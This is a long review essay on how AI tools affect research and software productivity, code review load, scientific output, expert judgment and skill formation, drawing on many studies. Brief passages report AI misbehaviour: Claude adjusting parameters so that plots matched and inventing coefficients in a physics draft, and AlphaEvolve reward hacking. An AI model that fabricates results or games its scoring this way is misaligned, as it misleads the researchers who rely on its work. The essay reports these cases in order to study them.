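AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for the developer's colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and it grew with use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

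The gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer parts of the codebase (44%) than in parts created before 2022 (12%, which could be chance). This is consistent with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured in large, mature projects.

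Some of the time saved on coding went into reviewing more code. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person also fell, from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for size.

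Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only when someone notices a serious problem, and fewer people were now looking for one. Code that works but is hard to maintain would not show up in this measure for a long time, if at all.

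The doubling of merged pull requests at this company is compatible with the small rise in releases on GitHub. Pull requests come before releases, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large gain in pull requests, of about 150%. In the company study, He and colleagues did not measure releases or how much customers used the new features. The low rate of reversals suggests that most of the code worked, but it doesn't show that customers wanted the features. The company could therefore have merged twice as many working changes while its customers saw only a modest improvement.

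### More papers, and perhaps fewer topics

Scientists who save time can write more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review, up to June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first such abstract. In an archive that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, authors posted 36% more papers after adopting AI than similar authors who hadn't adopted it. The difference was 53% in a biology archive and 60% in one for social science and law.

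The gain was largest for researchers who probably don't have English as their first language. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it reached 89% in the biology archive. This suggests that much of the time saved was in writing, although the detector can't show what else an author used AI for.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet pointed out in a comment on the paper that dating adoption this way can make output appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose an author's underlying rate of output never changes and the detector flags a random 15% of papers. The author seems to adopt AI in the month of the first flagged paper, so the month before must contain no flagged papers. Months with few papers are the most likely to contain none, so output in the month before adoption is lower than usual on average. Output then seems to rise by about 18% (1/0.85).

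Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that this happens in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, but show that it can't explain the whole result. When they flagged papers at random, at the same rate as their detector, the real data still showed a gain about 13% larger than the random flags did. A second method, which included future adopters in the comparison group, gave 7%, which they regard as a lower bound. A third compared the same authors in early 2022 and early 2024 and gave 17% to 25%, but it had no control group. All these figures are well below the original ones. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase, because the researchers who adopted it may have been about to write more anyway.

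More papers may also mean more work for reviewers. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference by mid-2024, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Editors can therefore no longer use polished writing as a rough sign of care when quickly deciding which papers deserve a closer look.

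*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers a much longer period, going back to 1980. The researchers used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for research that used AI methods. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" mainly means machine learning for analysing data. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Teams on AI papers were also smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists (an average of 1.99, compared with 2.89 on other papers).

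These ratios can't be read as gains from AI. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new methods. Productive scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users, since one AI paper is enough. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with thirty papers would count as AI users, compared with 3% of scientists with three. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause.

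A widely cited 2024 preprint on AI in materials research should carry no weight, because MIT disavowed it in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. In the preprint, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials after their company gave them an AI tool.

AI may also affect which topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how wide an area random samples covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than other papers. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may explain the difference. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results.

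The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed. Computer science narrowed steadily, but the trend began long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers did seem to become more alike after 2022, largely because journals had standardised passages such as licences and lists of contributors. Removing 105 stock phrases eliminated most of the apparent narrowing.

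Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence of broadening, since authors who adopted language models cited newer work and were more likely to cite books. AI methods may still draw the scientists who use them towards problems with plenty of data, but there is little sign so far that chatbots have narrowed whole fields.

Scientists could also use the time they save to improve each paper instead of writing another. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, give a reason to doubt that they will. In their mathematical model, a researcher stops refining a paper when another hour would be worth more on the next project. That point comes sooner if AI lets the researcher get more done in an hour on the next project. Saving time on tedious tasks can therefore lead to less careful papers, even when AI does those tasks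 as well as an expert.

### A research sprint

When a whole team saves time, its members may produce material faster than their colleagues can read it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and a silent observer with each team logged what happened to the AI's output.

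The tools quickly produced ideas, plans and text, but all three teams said they had no time to take it all in. Two of them said they "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team stopped using AI to design its experiment. On another team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypotheses full of unexplained acronyms, and teammates who hadn't seen the conversation found it hard to understand. The observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, but the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. People may have made those decisions privately, or the observers may have failed to keep up.

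Sankaran and Banerjee's full title says that the AI worked and the research didn't, which goes further than their evidence. Nobody scored the teams' papers, and no team worked without AI. Twelve people with 100 minutes to write a paper would probably have cut corners even without AI. An automated system given the same problem did produce a complete draft, but nobody judged its quality either. Sankaran and Banerjee present the sprint as a source of hypotheses about how AI affects teams, which is a better way to treat it.

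### What holds the work up

The bottlenecks in these studies fall into four groups: checking work, choosing what to do, coordinating with other people, and the physical and computing limits on experiments.

Checking is the best-documented use of the saved time, and the clearest measurement comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the load on reviewers doubled. Open-source AI projects show a weaker sign of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 2,135 code repositories, reports that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

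Researchers face a similar problem when they use AI to read the literature. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud as they searched for papers and developed ideas with AI. The tools' answers sounded equally confident whether or not they were right, so participants struggled to tell which claims needed checking, and using the tools often added mental effort instead of saving it. Contested claims take longest to check. When the climate scientists in Buck and colleagues' study edited an AI's draft, the introduction took half an hour, while the section on whether the Atlantic currents had slowed took nearly 15 of the project's 46.5 hours and went through 30 versions.

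AI is easing this bottleneck more than the others. Automated reviewers now read most pull requests at He and colleagues' company, and Anthropic uses one too. But people still have plenty to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found that using AI for review did not appear to remove the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code. Peer review has more room for improvement. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, expects conferences to receive a flood of mediocre papers, but points out that agents could rerun a paper's experiments and check its proofs line by line, which few human reviewers have time to do.

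Choosing what to do is harder to automate. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas and compared them with human-written papers in the same areas. The AI's ideas were more alike, stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from and had less in common with what researchers went on to study. The ideas weren't necessarily bad, since researchers may have overlooked good ones. There is better evidence that AI can help choose experiments. In *TasteVal*, where people had already set the problem, a model chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts did.

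Of the four bottlenecks, AI shows the least sign of easing coordination. The best measurement comes from a field experiment by Farach and colleagues, described by Sankaran and Banerjee, with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs of employees talked a task through and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and they were less likely to finish one. Differences in the timing of sessions and in who dropped out may explain part of this, and the grading favoured longer documents. Still, the result suggests that adding AI to a conversation between colleagues doesn't automatically help them work together. Sankaran and Banerjee propose tools that let teammates see each other's AI sessions and decide together what to accept, but nobody has yet tested whether these would help.

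Experiments also need equipment. OpenAI's researchers quickly refilled most of the processors freed from Astra, which suggests they had been short of computing capacity. Laboratory sciences have tighter limits because AI can't supply measurements that nobody has made. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that as reasoning becomes abundant, time on instruments such as particle accelerators and telescopes will limit science more.

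For comparison, DeBardeleben describes a mathematical problem in which a computer can both propose and check answers, so researchers don't have to wait for experiments. The task is to find the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. Researchers keep a public table of the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and early October 2026, they replaced records 192 times, improving 80 entries. The record of older updates is incomplete, and nobody has shown that AI caused the surge.

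AI can ease physical limits indirectly by getting more out of each experiment, as the model in *TasteVal* did. A good simulation can also rule out many candidates before anyone books time on an instrument. Automated laboratories can ease these limits further where samples and procedures are standard, but they help much less when a field depends on a unique specimen or an event that can't be repeated.

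## What do experts learn from doing routine work?

When an AI agent fixes a broken experiment, the researcher may never find out why it broke. Whether the researcher loses anything as a result depends on how people learn to make good judgments, which psychologists and engineers studied long before AI could write code.

### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often confident professionals are wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation brings an answer to mind from memory. For example, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell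 that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers later worked out which signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Experience produces this kind of skill only if the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies provide such cues, but the future price of a single stock doesn't, so years of trading don't make anyone's hunches about it trustworthy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience makes an expert only if the task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate.

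Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made each new case look like further proof of skill.

Experts also tend to be good at some parts of their job and poor at others. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices reliably but signs of fraud much less reliably. The auditor can't easily tell which of these judgments to trust, because people often feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

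### Fast and slow feedback in research

Researchers get quick feedback on some decisions and very slow feedback on others. A coding mistake may produce an error message within seconds, and a small experiment often gives a result within hours. But it can take months or years to find out whether a project was worth doing, and even then the answer is often unclear, because poor execution can make a good idea fail. Researchers therefore tend to get good at debugging, reading plots and designing single experiments well before they get good at choosing problems.

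Suppose a researcher gets results from four small experiments on each of 250 working days a year and finishes four projects a year. After five years, they have seen 5,000 experimental results but only 20 project outcomes. If half the projects succeeded, the researcher could estimate their underlying success rate only to within about 22 percentage points, so they could have become much better at choosing projects without being able to tell.

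Skill at tasks with quick feedback, such as debugging, helps with decisions whose results take longer to see, such as choosing projects. Someone who knows what usually breaks can better judge which projects are feasible. But an excellent debugger may still choose poor research questions, just as an auditor who is good at checking invoices may miss fraud.

Researchers can also look for substitutes for slow feedback. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests several in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). One is to list research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Another is to compare what you expected from an idea you once had with what happens when somebody else tries it. Olah expects this feedback to be worse than the result of trying an idea yourself, but available for far more ideas.

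That can be a good trade. Suppose each idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and a mentor judges it correctly 70% of the time. By the standard measure, each verdict carries about 12% as much information as the true outcome. If the mentor's mistakes were independent, verdicts on 40 ideas would provide as much information as nearly five completed projects, which in the earlier example took more than a year. In practice, a mentor's mistakes have a pattern, and a student who learns from one mentor will learn it too. Olah quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that his best work was mostly on ideas they had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose dismissed ideas were bad are less likely to tell the story.

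Olah also warns against spending so long looking for the perfect problem that one never does hands-on work. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which often means doing its routine parts.

### Research taste as a stock

Research taste can be thought of as a stock, like savings or machinery. Researchers add to it by running experiments or closely following other people's. It also loses value over time, partly because people forget, and partly because their field moves on to questions where the old intuitions no longer apply. In symbols:

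taste next year = (1 − d) × taste this year + (experiments seen × lesson from each)

Here d is the share of the stock that loses its value each year. Nobody can measure taste in units this exact, but made-up numbers show how the stock behaves. Suppose d is 20% and a researcher's experiments add 10 units a year. The stock eventually settles at 50, where the 10 units gained replace the 10 lost. Now suppose AI takes over so much of the work that experiments add only 5 units a year:

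| | Practice adds 10 a year | Practice adds 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran who starts with 50, after one year | 50 | 45 |
| The same veteran after three years | 50 | 38 |
| Newcomer who starts with 0, after three years | 24 | 12 |

The veteran loses a tenth of their stock in the first year, which would be easy to miss, especially if their output has doubled. The newcomer has half as much taste from the start as they would otherwise have had. The stock is harder to maintain in a field that moves faster. If d were 40%, even the full 10 units a year would support a stock of only 25.

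Taste is also largely specific to a field. Some habits carry over, such as planning experiments that could prove you wrong, but even an excellent chemist has no intuition for which language model experiments will be informative until they have seen many of them.

An inexperienced researcher could try to compensate by thinking harder about each experiment, but the returns soon diminish. Suppose the researcher thinks of several designs, whose quality follows a bell curve, and picks the best. On average, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before. This assumes that the researcher can recognise the best design, which itself requires taste.

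### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers met the same problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants where a computer controlled a process, such as chemical production, and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. The designers had automated every task they knew how to automate, so the operator was left with mostly hard tasks and no longer got the practice that used to prepare people for them.

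An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Manual skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a novice. Yet the operator will have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

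Automation also puts operators' knowledge of how the plant works at risk. Bainbridge argues that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. They won't retain what they learn in a classroom without practice. The first automated plants seemed to run well, but former manual operators were monitoring them. Bainbridge reports a concern that these operators were "riding on their skills" from manual work, which later generations would not have.

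Supervising the computer does little to maintain these skills. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. A common remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A plant that rarely fails also gives its operators the least practice, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well.

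Parts of this argument apply to research better than others. A researcher rarely has to take over from an agent within seconds, and Bainbridge notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Researchers can look things up, rerun a test or ask a colleague. But they still need to notice that something is wrong and know what to check. Both depend on knowledge that Bainbridge says people get only from practice.

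In early 2026, the physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through a calculation in theoretical physics and got a publishable paper in two weeks instead of a year. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, points out that Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days, but had adjusted parameters to make plots match and had invented coefficients. Schwartz noticed, among other things, a suspicious logarithmic term. The essay says he could do this because he had worked out similar terms by hand many times. That is plausible, but a single case can't show which part of his decades of experience made the difference, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

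### What researchers say they learn

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes interviews with eight AI researchers, conducted for Epoch AI before coding agents could do much of this work. Two of them expected agents to write experiments from a description in ordinary language within five years. Agents can already do this, well before the five years are up. Two participants also said that researchers need to know the details of how an experiment works, even if an agent could build it. One said that in truly new work, writing the code yourself and "seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research. If something later goes wrong, the researcher can check those decisions for the cause.

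Owen also found that research returns to earlier questions. A researcher who hits a bug guesses its cause and runs a small experiment to test the guess, and sometimes the result reveals something important about the original question. An agent that fixes the bug and reports only that the code now works would leave out any such finding.

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude, and some reported something similar. One explained that tracking down a hard bug by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help with the bug but does help you understand the whole system. With Claude, there was "a lot less of that going on". Another used to try every setting of a new tool and could then answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask AI. Some worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable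 to supervise Claude, which takes the same skills.

Others disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary. These are impressions from people who work at the company that sells the tool, and few people can tell how their own judgment is changing. But they do give a more specific picture of the loss, because staff missed what they used to learn incidentally while working towards an answer.

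*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) raises the concern that the loss could reinforce itself. Doctoral students learn what can go wrong in the code when they spend weeks rebuilding a baseline (an existing method to compare a new one with). If they skip this work, they may supervise agents less well, do weaker research as a result, and then rely on agents even more. Whether this happens depends partly on how they use the weeks they save.

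### Could more experiments make up for it?

The best answer to these worries is that agents let researchers run far more experiments and see far more outcomes. If taste comes from experience with experiments, AI could help researchers develop it faster. The number of experiments per person has already risen at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the team that trains new models used Claude Code to run many extra experiments, and one engineer said a cycle of building and feedback that used to take a couple of weeks could now take a couple of hours.

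AI could improve researchers' learning most where feedback is slow and scarce. Raffel expects agents to speed up the research cycle and let people explore more ideas in parallel. If a project took one month instead of three, a researcher would see twelve project outcomes a year instead of four, which is feedback that debugging by hand can't provide.

How much someone learns, however, depends on both the number of experiments and the lesson from each:

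learning compared with before = (increase in experiments) × (share of the old lesson that each still teaches)

Suppose agents let a researcher run 5 times as many experiments. If the researcher learns 30% as much from each one as before, total learning rises to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 times its old level. At 10%, it falls to half its old level. The break-even point is 20%, or 10% if agents allow 10 times as many experiments. These percentages are invented, and whether total learning rises or falls depends largely on the real ones.

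Limited attention alone will reduce how much a researcher learns from each experiment. Suppose a researcher used to run 10 experiments a week and spend an hour thinking about each result, and now runs 50. Spending an hour on each result would take more than a full working week. If the researcher still has 10 hours for this, each result gets 12 minutes, a fifth of the old time. If learning were proportional to time, the total learned from results would stay the same. Since the first few minutes with a result probably teach the most, the researcher should learn more in total from the results of 50 experiments, but they also lose whatever they used to learn from building and fixing the experiments.

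The answer may therefore differ from skill to skill. In the same illustration, someone who reads every result but never opens the code might keep 30% of the lesson about which ideas work and 5% of the lesson about how experiments break. They would learn which ideas work 1.5 times as fast as before, but learn how experiments break only a quarter as fast. Running experiments in parallel also has a drawback, because the researcher can't use the result of one to design the next.

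More results also help only if researchers can interpret them correctly. When an idea fails, a researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or the agent tested it badly. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew far too broad a conclusion from a few failed attempts. Like the physician with unwashed hands, someone who took fifty such conclusions at face value would grow more confident with each misleading result.

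People who work with agents develop new skills, including a feel for when to trust them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied the use of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions to mathematical problems by repeatedly rewriting programs and scoring the results. To use it well, people needed an intuition that came only from direct experience. They changed a constraint or a penalty, ran the search again and watched what happened, which was much more efficient than trying to understand every solution in full. They also had to watch for *reward hacking*, in which the system scores well without solving the intended problem. Users learn from this fast feedback, but much of what they learn is about the tool and may quickly lose value when a new model replaces the old one.

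The game of Go is a more encouraging example. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that human players' moves became better and more original after programs surpassed them. But a Go program can rate a player's move within seconds, and researchers have no comparable tool for rating their choice of problem. The example therefore supports using AI for feedback more than handing the work over to it.

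### Which routine tasks teach something

Some routine work teaches almost nothing. One researcher Owen interviewed painstakingly maintained a spreadsheet of training jobs and looked up how to submit each one to the scheduler. A mistake might waste a day, but doing this repeatedly doesn't teach a researcher which experiments are worth running, so handing it to an agent is almost entirely a gain.

Debugging an analysis is also routine work, in that the student can check the result, but it plausibly teaches her something. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* describes two imaginary students who each spend a year on an analysis. One debugs her own code and tracks down her own sign errors, and by the end she can look at a plot and tell that something is wrong before checking. The other hands the debugging to an agent and publishes an equally solid paper, but learns almost nothing. The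 example illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it.

*AI for Auto-Research* recommends leaving mechanical and repetitive work to AI and keeping judgment and interpretation for people. People would then keep doing tasks that obviously teach something, such as planning an experiment, where a junior researcher learns what makes evidence decisive. But debugging looks mechanical, so it could be left to AI even though researchers may develop much of their judgment by doing it.

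A researcher can know that debugging teaches more on average than formatting references without knowing which bug will teach them something important. The astrophysicist's essay argues that nobody can separate the useful parts of routine work from the useless parts in advance, because you may not discover for years which afternoon of debugging mattered. That is probably true of single afternoons, but it doesn't follow for whole categories of work, and the essay itself accepts using AI to look up plotting commands and citation formats.

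How much a task teaches also depends on who does it. A newcomer may learn a lot from their first ten failed training runs, while a veteran has seen such failures before. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers carry out their methods without AI until they are competent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model can already predict the outcome. Such practice takes time and produces nothing new, so it is unclear who will pay for it. The same question arises in economic models of apprenticeship.

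Gusev and Bernal Neira would go further in dropping old skills. They compare some research skills to arithmetic after the calculator, which people still need to understand but no longer need to do quickly. But they admit that people may come to understand a skill by practising it, so a skill with no direct use could still be necessary as training.

An experiment could test whether people learn from doing a given routine task. Researchers could randomly divide newcomers into two groups for several months, with one group debugging its own failed runs and the other handing them to an agent. Both groups would work the same hours, so the second could use the time saved to run more experiments. Afterwards, everyone would work without AI on problems that neither group had practised, such as predicting which of two experiments will fail or finding an error planted in a set of results. Researchers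 could also compare the groups' scores on *TasteVal*, which measures how efficiently people choose experiments. If the debuggers did better, that would suggest debugging had taught them more than the extra experiments taught the other group. In the same trial with job spreadsheets, the group that did the task itself should have no such advantage.

Trials of learning with AI have tested parts of this, but most were short and studied learners. Evidence on established researchers is scarcer. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* points out that there is no direct evidence on how leaving the mental work of writing to AI affects working scientists' understanding.

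A research group could get weaker evidence with little effort by having people write down what they think caused each failure before they or an agent find out. If their guesses are usually right from the start, they have little left to learn from the task. If the guesses are often wrong but improve with practice, people are learning from it. Comparing people who fix the bugs themselves with people who only read the agent's explanation would then suggest how much they still learn when they delegate the work. Writing down a guess may also help people learn more from each result, including results from experiments an agent ran.

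## Do people learn less when AI helps them do the task?

Researchers can test this by giving some people AI for a task, then testing everyone without it on what the task should have taught them. In the best-known trial of this kind with programmers, those who had used AI did clearly worse on the test. But in other trials, AI users learned as much as everyone else or more, so it matters how people use AI.

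### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can work on one task while it waits for another. None of the participants had used Trio before, but all had written Python for more than a year, and over half had at least seven years of coding experience.

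Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone got a short explanation of the concepts and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. It didn't test writing code, because programmers can easily look up syntax.

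The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. That gap is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

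The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, and people with AI ran into one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but fixing others required knowledge that the quiz tested. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer calls one of Trio's functions and forgets to wait for its result, and fixing this requires understanding how Trio runs functions. Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned to debug by resolving such errors themselves, although the trial didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI. If they are right, researchers may lose similar practice when an agent repairs their experiments.

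The trial may exaggerate the loss in one respect. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to master a library they might never use again. A programmer who needed Trio for next month's project might have asked the assistant more questions. But current coding agents leave users much less to do than a 2025 chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

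The finding about speed is weaker than the finding about learning. Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI group retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it. With those people excluded, the AI group was about 25% faster. The retypers scored no better than the people who pasted, so retyping a finished solution seems to have taught them nothing extra.

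### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
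| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. Time spent doesn't explain the difference, since the people who had AI fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. It also doesn't seem to matter much who wrote the code. The two people with the highest average score had let AI write it, much like the four in the first row, but then questioned the assistant until they understood it.

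The groups are too small to rank the six patterns. The 86%, for example, is an average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts and would have done well on the quiz anyway.

A rough calculation suggests that ability alone is unlikely to explain the 36-point difference between the two sets of patterns. The paper's effect size implies that quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve with that spread, the top half of people would average about 33 points more than the bottom half. For ability alone to produce the difference, nearly everyone who was going to score well would therefore have had to choose one of the last three patterns. A weaker tendency in the same direction is quite plausible, though, and would make asking for explanations look more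 useful than it is.

### A chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

A much larger trial avoided this problem by randomly varying the assistant instead of leaving everything to its users. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) studied mathematics practice at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and not answers, and some without AI. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

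KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results compared with pupils who had no AI:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative changes, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 points on the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The 17 in the programmers' trial is a difference in percentage points, so the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

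The tutor prevented the loss, but pupils who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils who worked alone and learned no more. Their practice scores were therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Professionals can probably make the same mistake, since someone who finishes more work with AI has even less reason than a pupil to suspect that they are learning less. General experience doesn't seem to protect people who are learning something new, either. In the Trio trial, the group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that whether someone is a learner depends on the subject, so a programmer with ten years' experience is a learner again when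 the library is unfamiliar.

The loss may be larger or smaller for professionals than for pupils. A pupil has to sit the exam without AI, while a professional usually keeps the tool and needs the missing knowledge mainly when AI fails or its output needs checking. Professionals also use the same systems for months, which gives them more chances to learn than four sessions do, and they find out when a mistake causes trouble. They already know enough to suspect some wrong answers. But they have deadlines, and their work isn't designed to teach them.

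### When AI users learn more

Customer-support workers seem to have kept some of their gains from an AI assistant even when they couldn't use it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company whose workers resolved about 15% more customer problems with the assistant, with the largest gains among new and less skilled workers. When the assistant went down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a review of this research.

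Unlike a tool that hands over a finished program, this one suggested replies during a live chat, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. Its developers had trained it on past chats and steered it towards the replies of the most successful workers. A new worker therefore saw a good answer to a real problem when they needed one, had to judge whether it fitted, and then saw how the customer reacted. Customers also tend to ask the same things, so a worker who has seen a good reply to a login problem twenty times will probably remember it when the tool is down.

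This explanation is plausible, but the outages don't test it. They are also evidence mainly about speed on familiar problems. A worker could remember many good replies and still be unable to diagnose a fault that is new to both them and the assistant, which is closer to what a researcher has to do.

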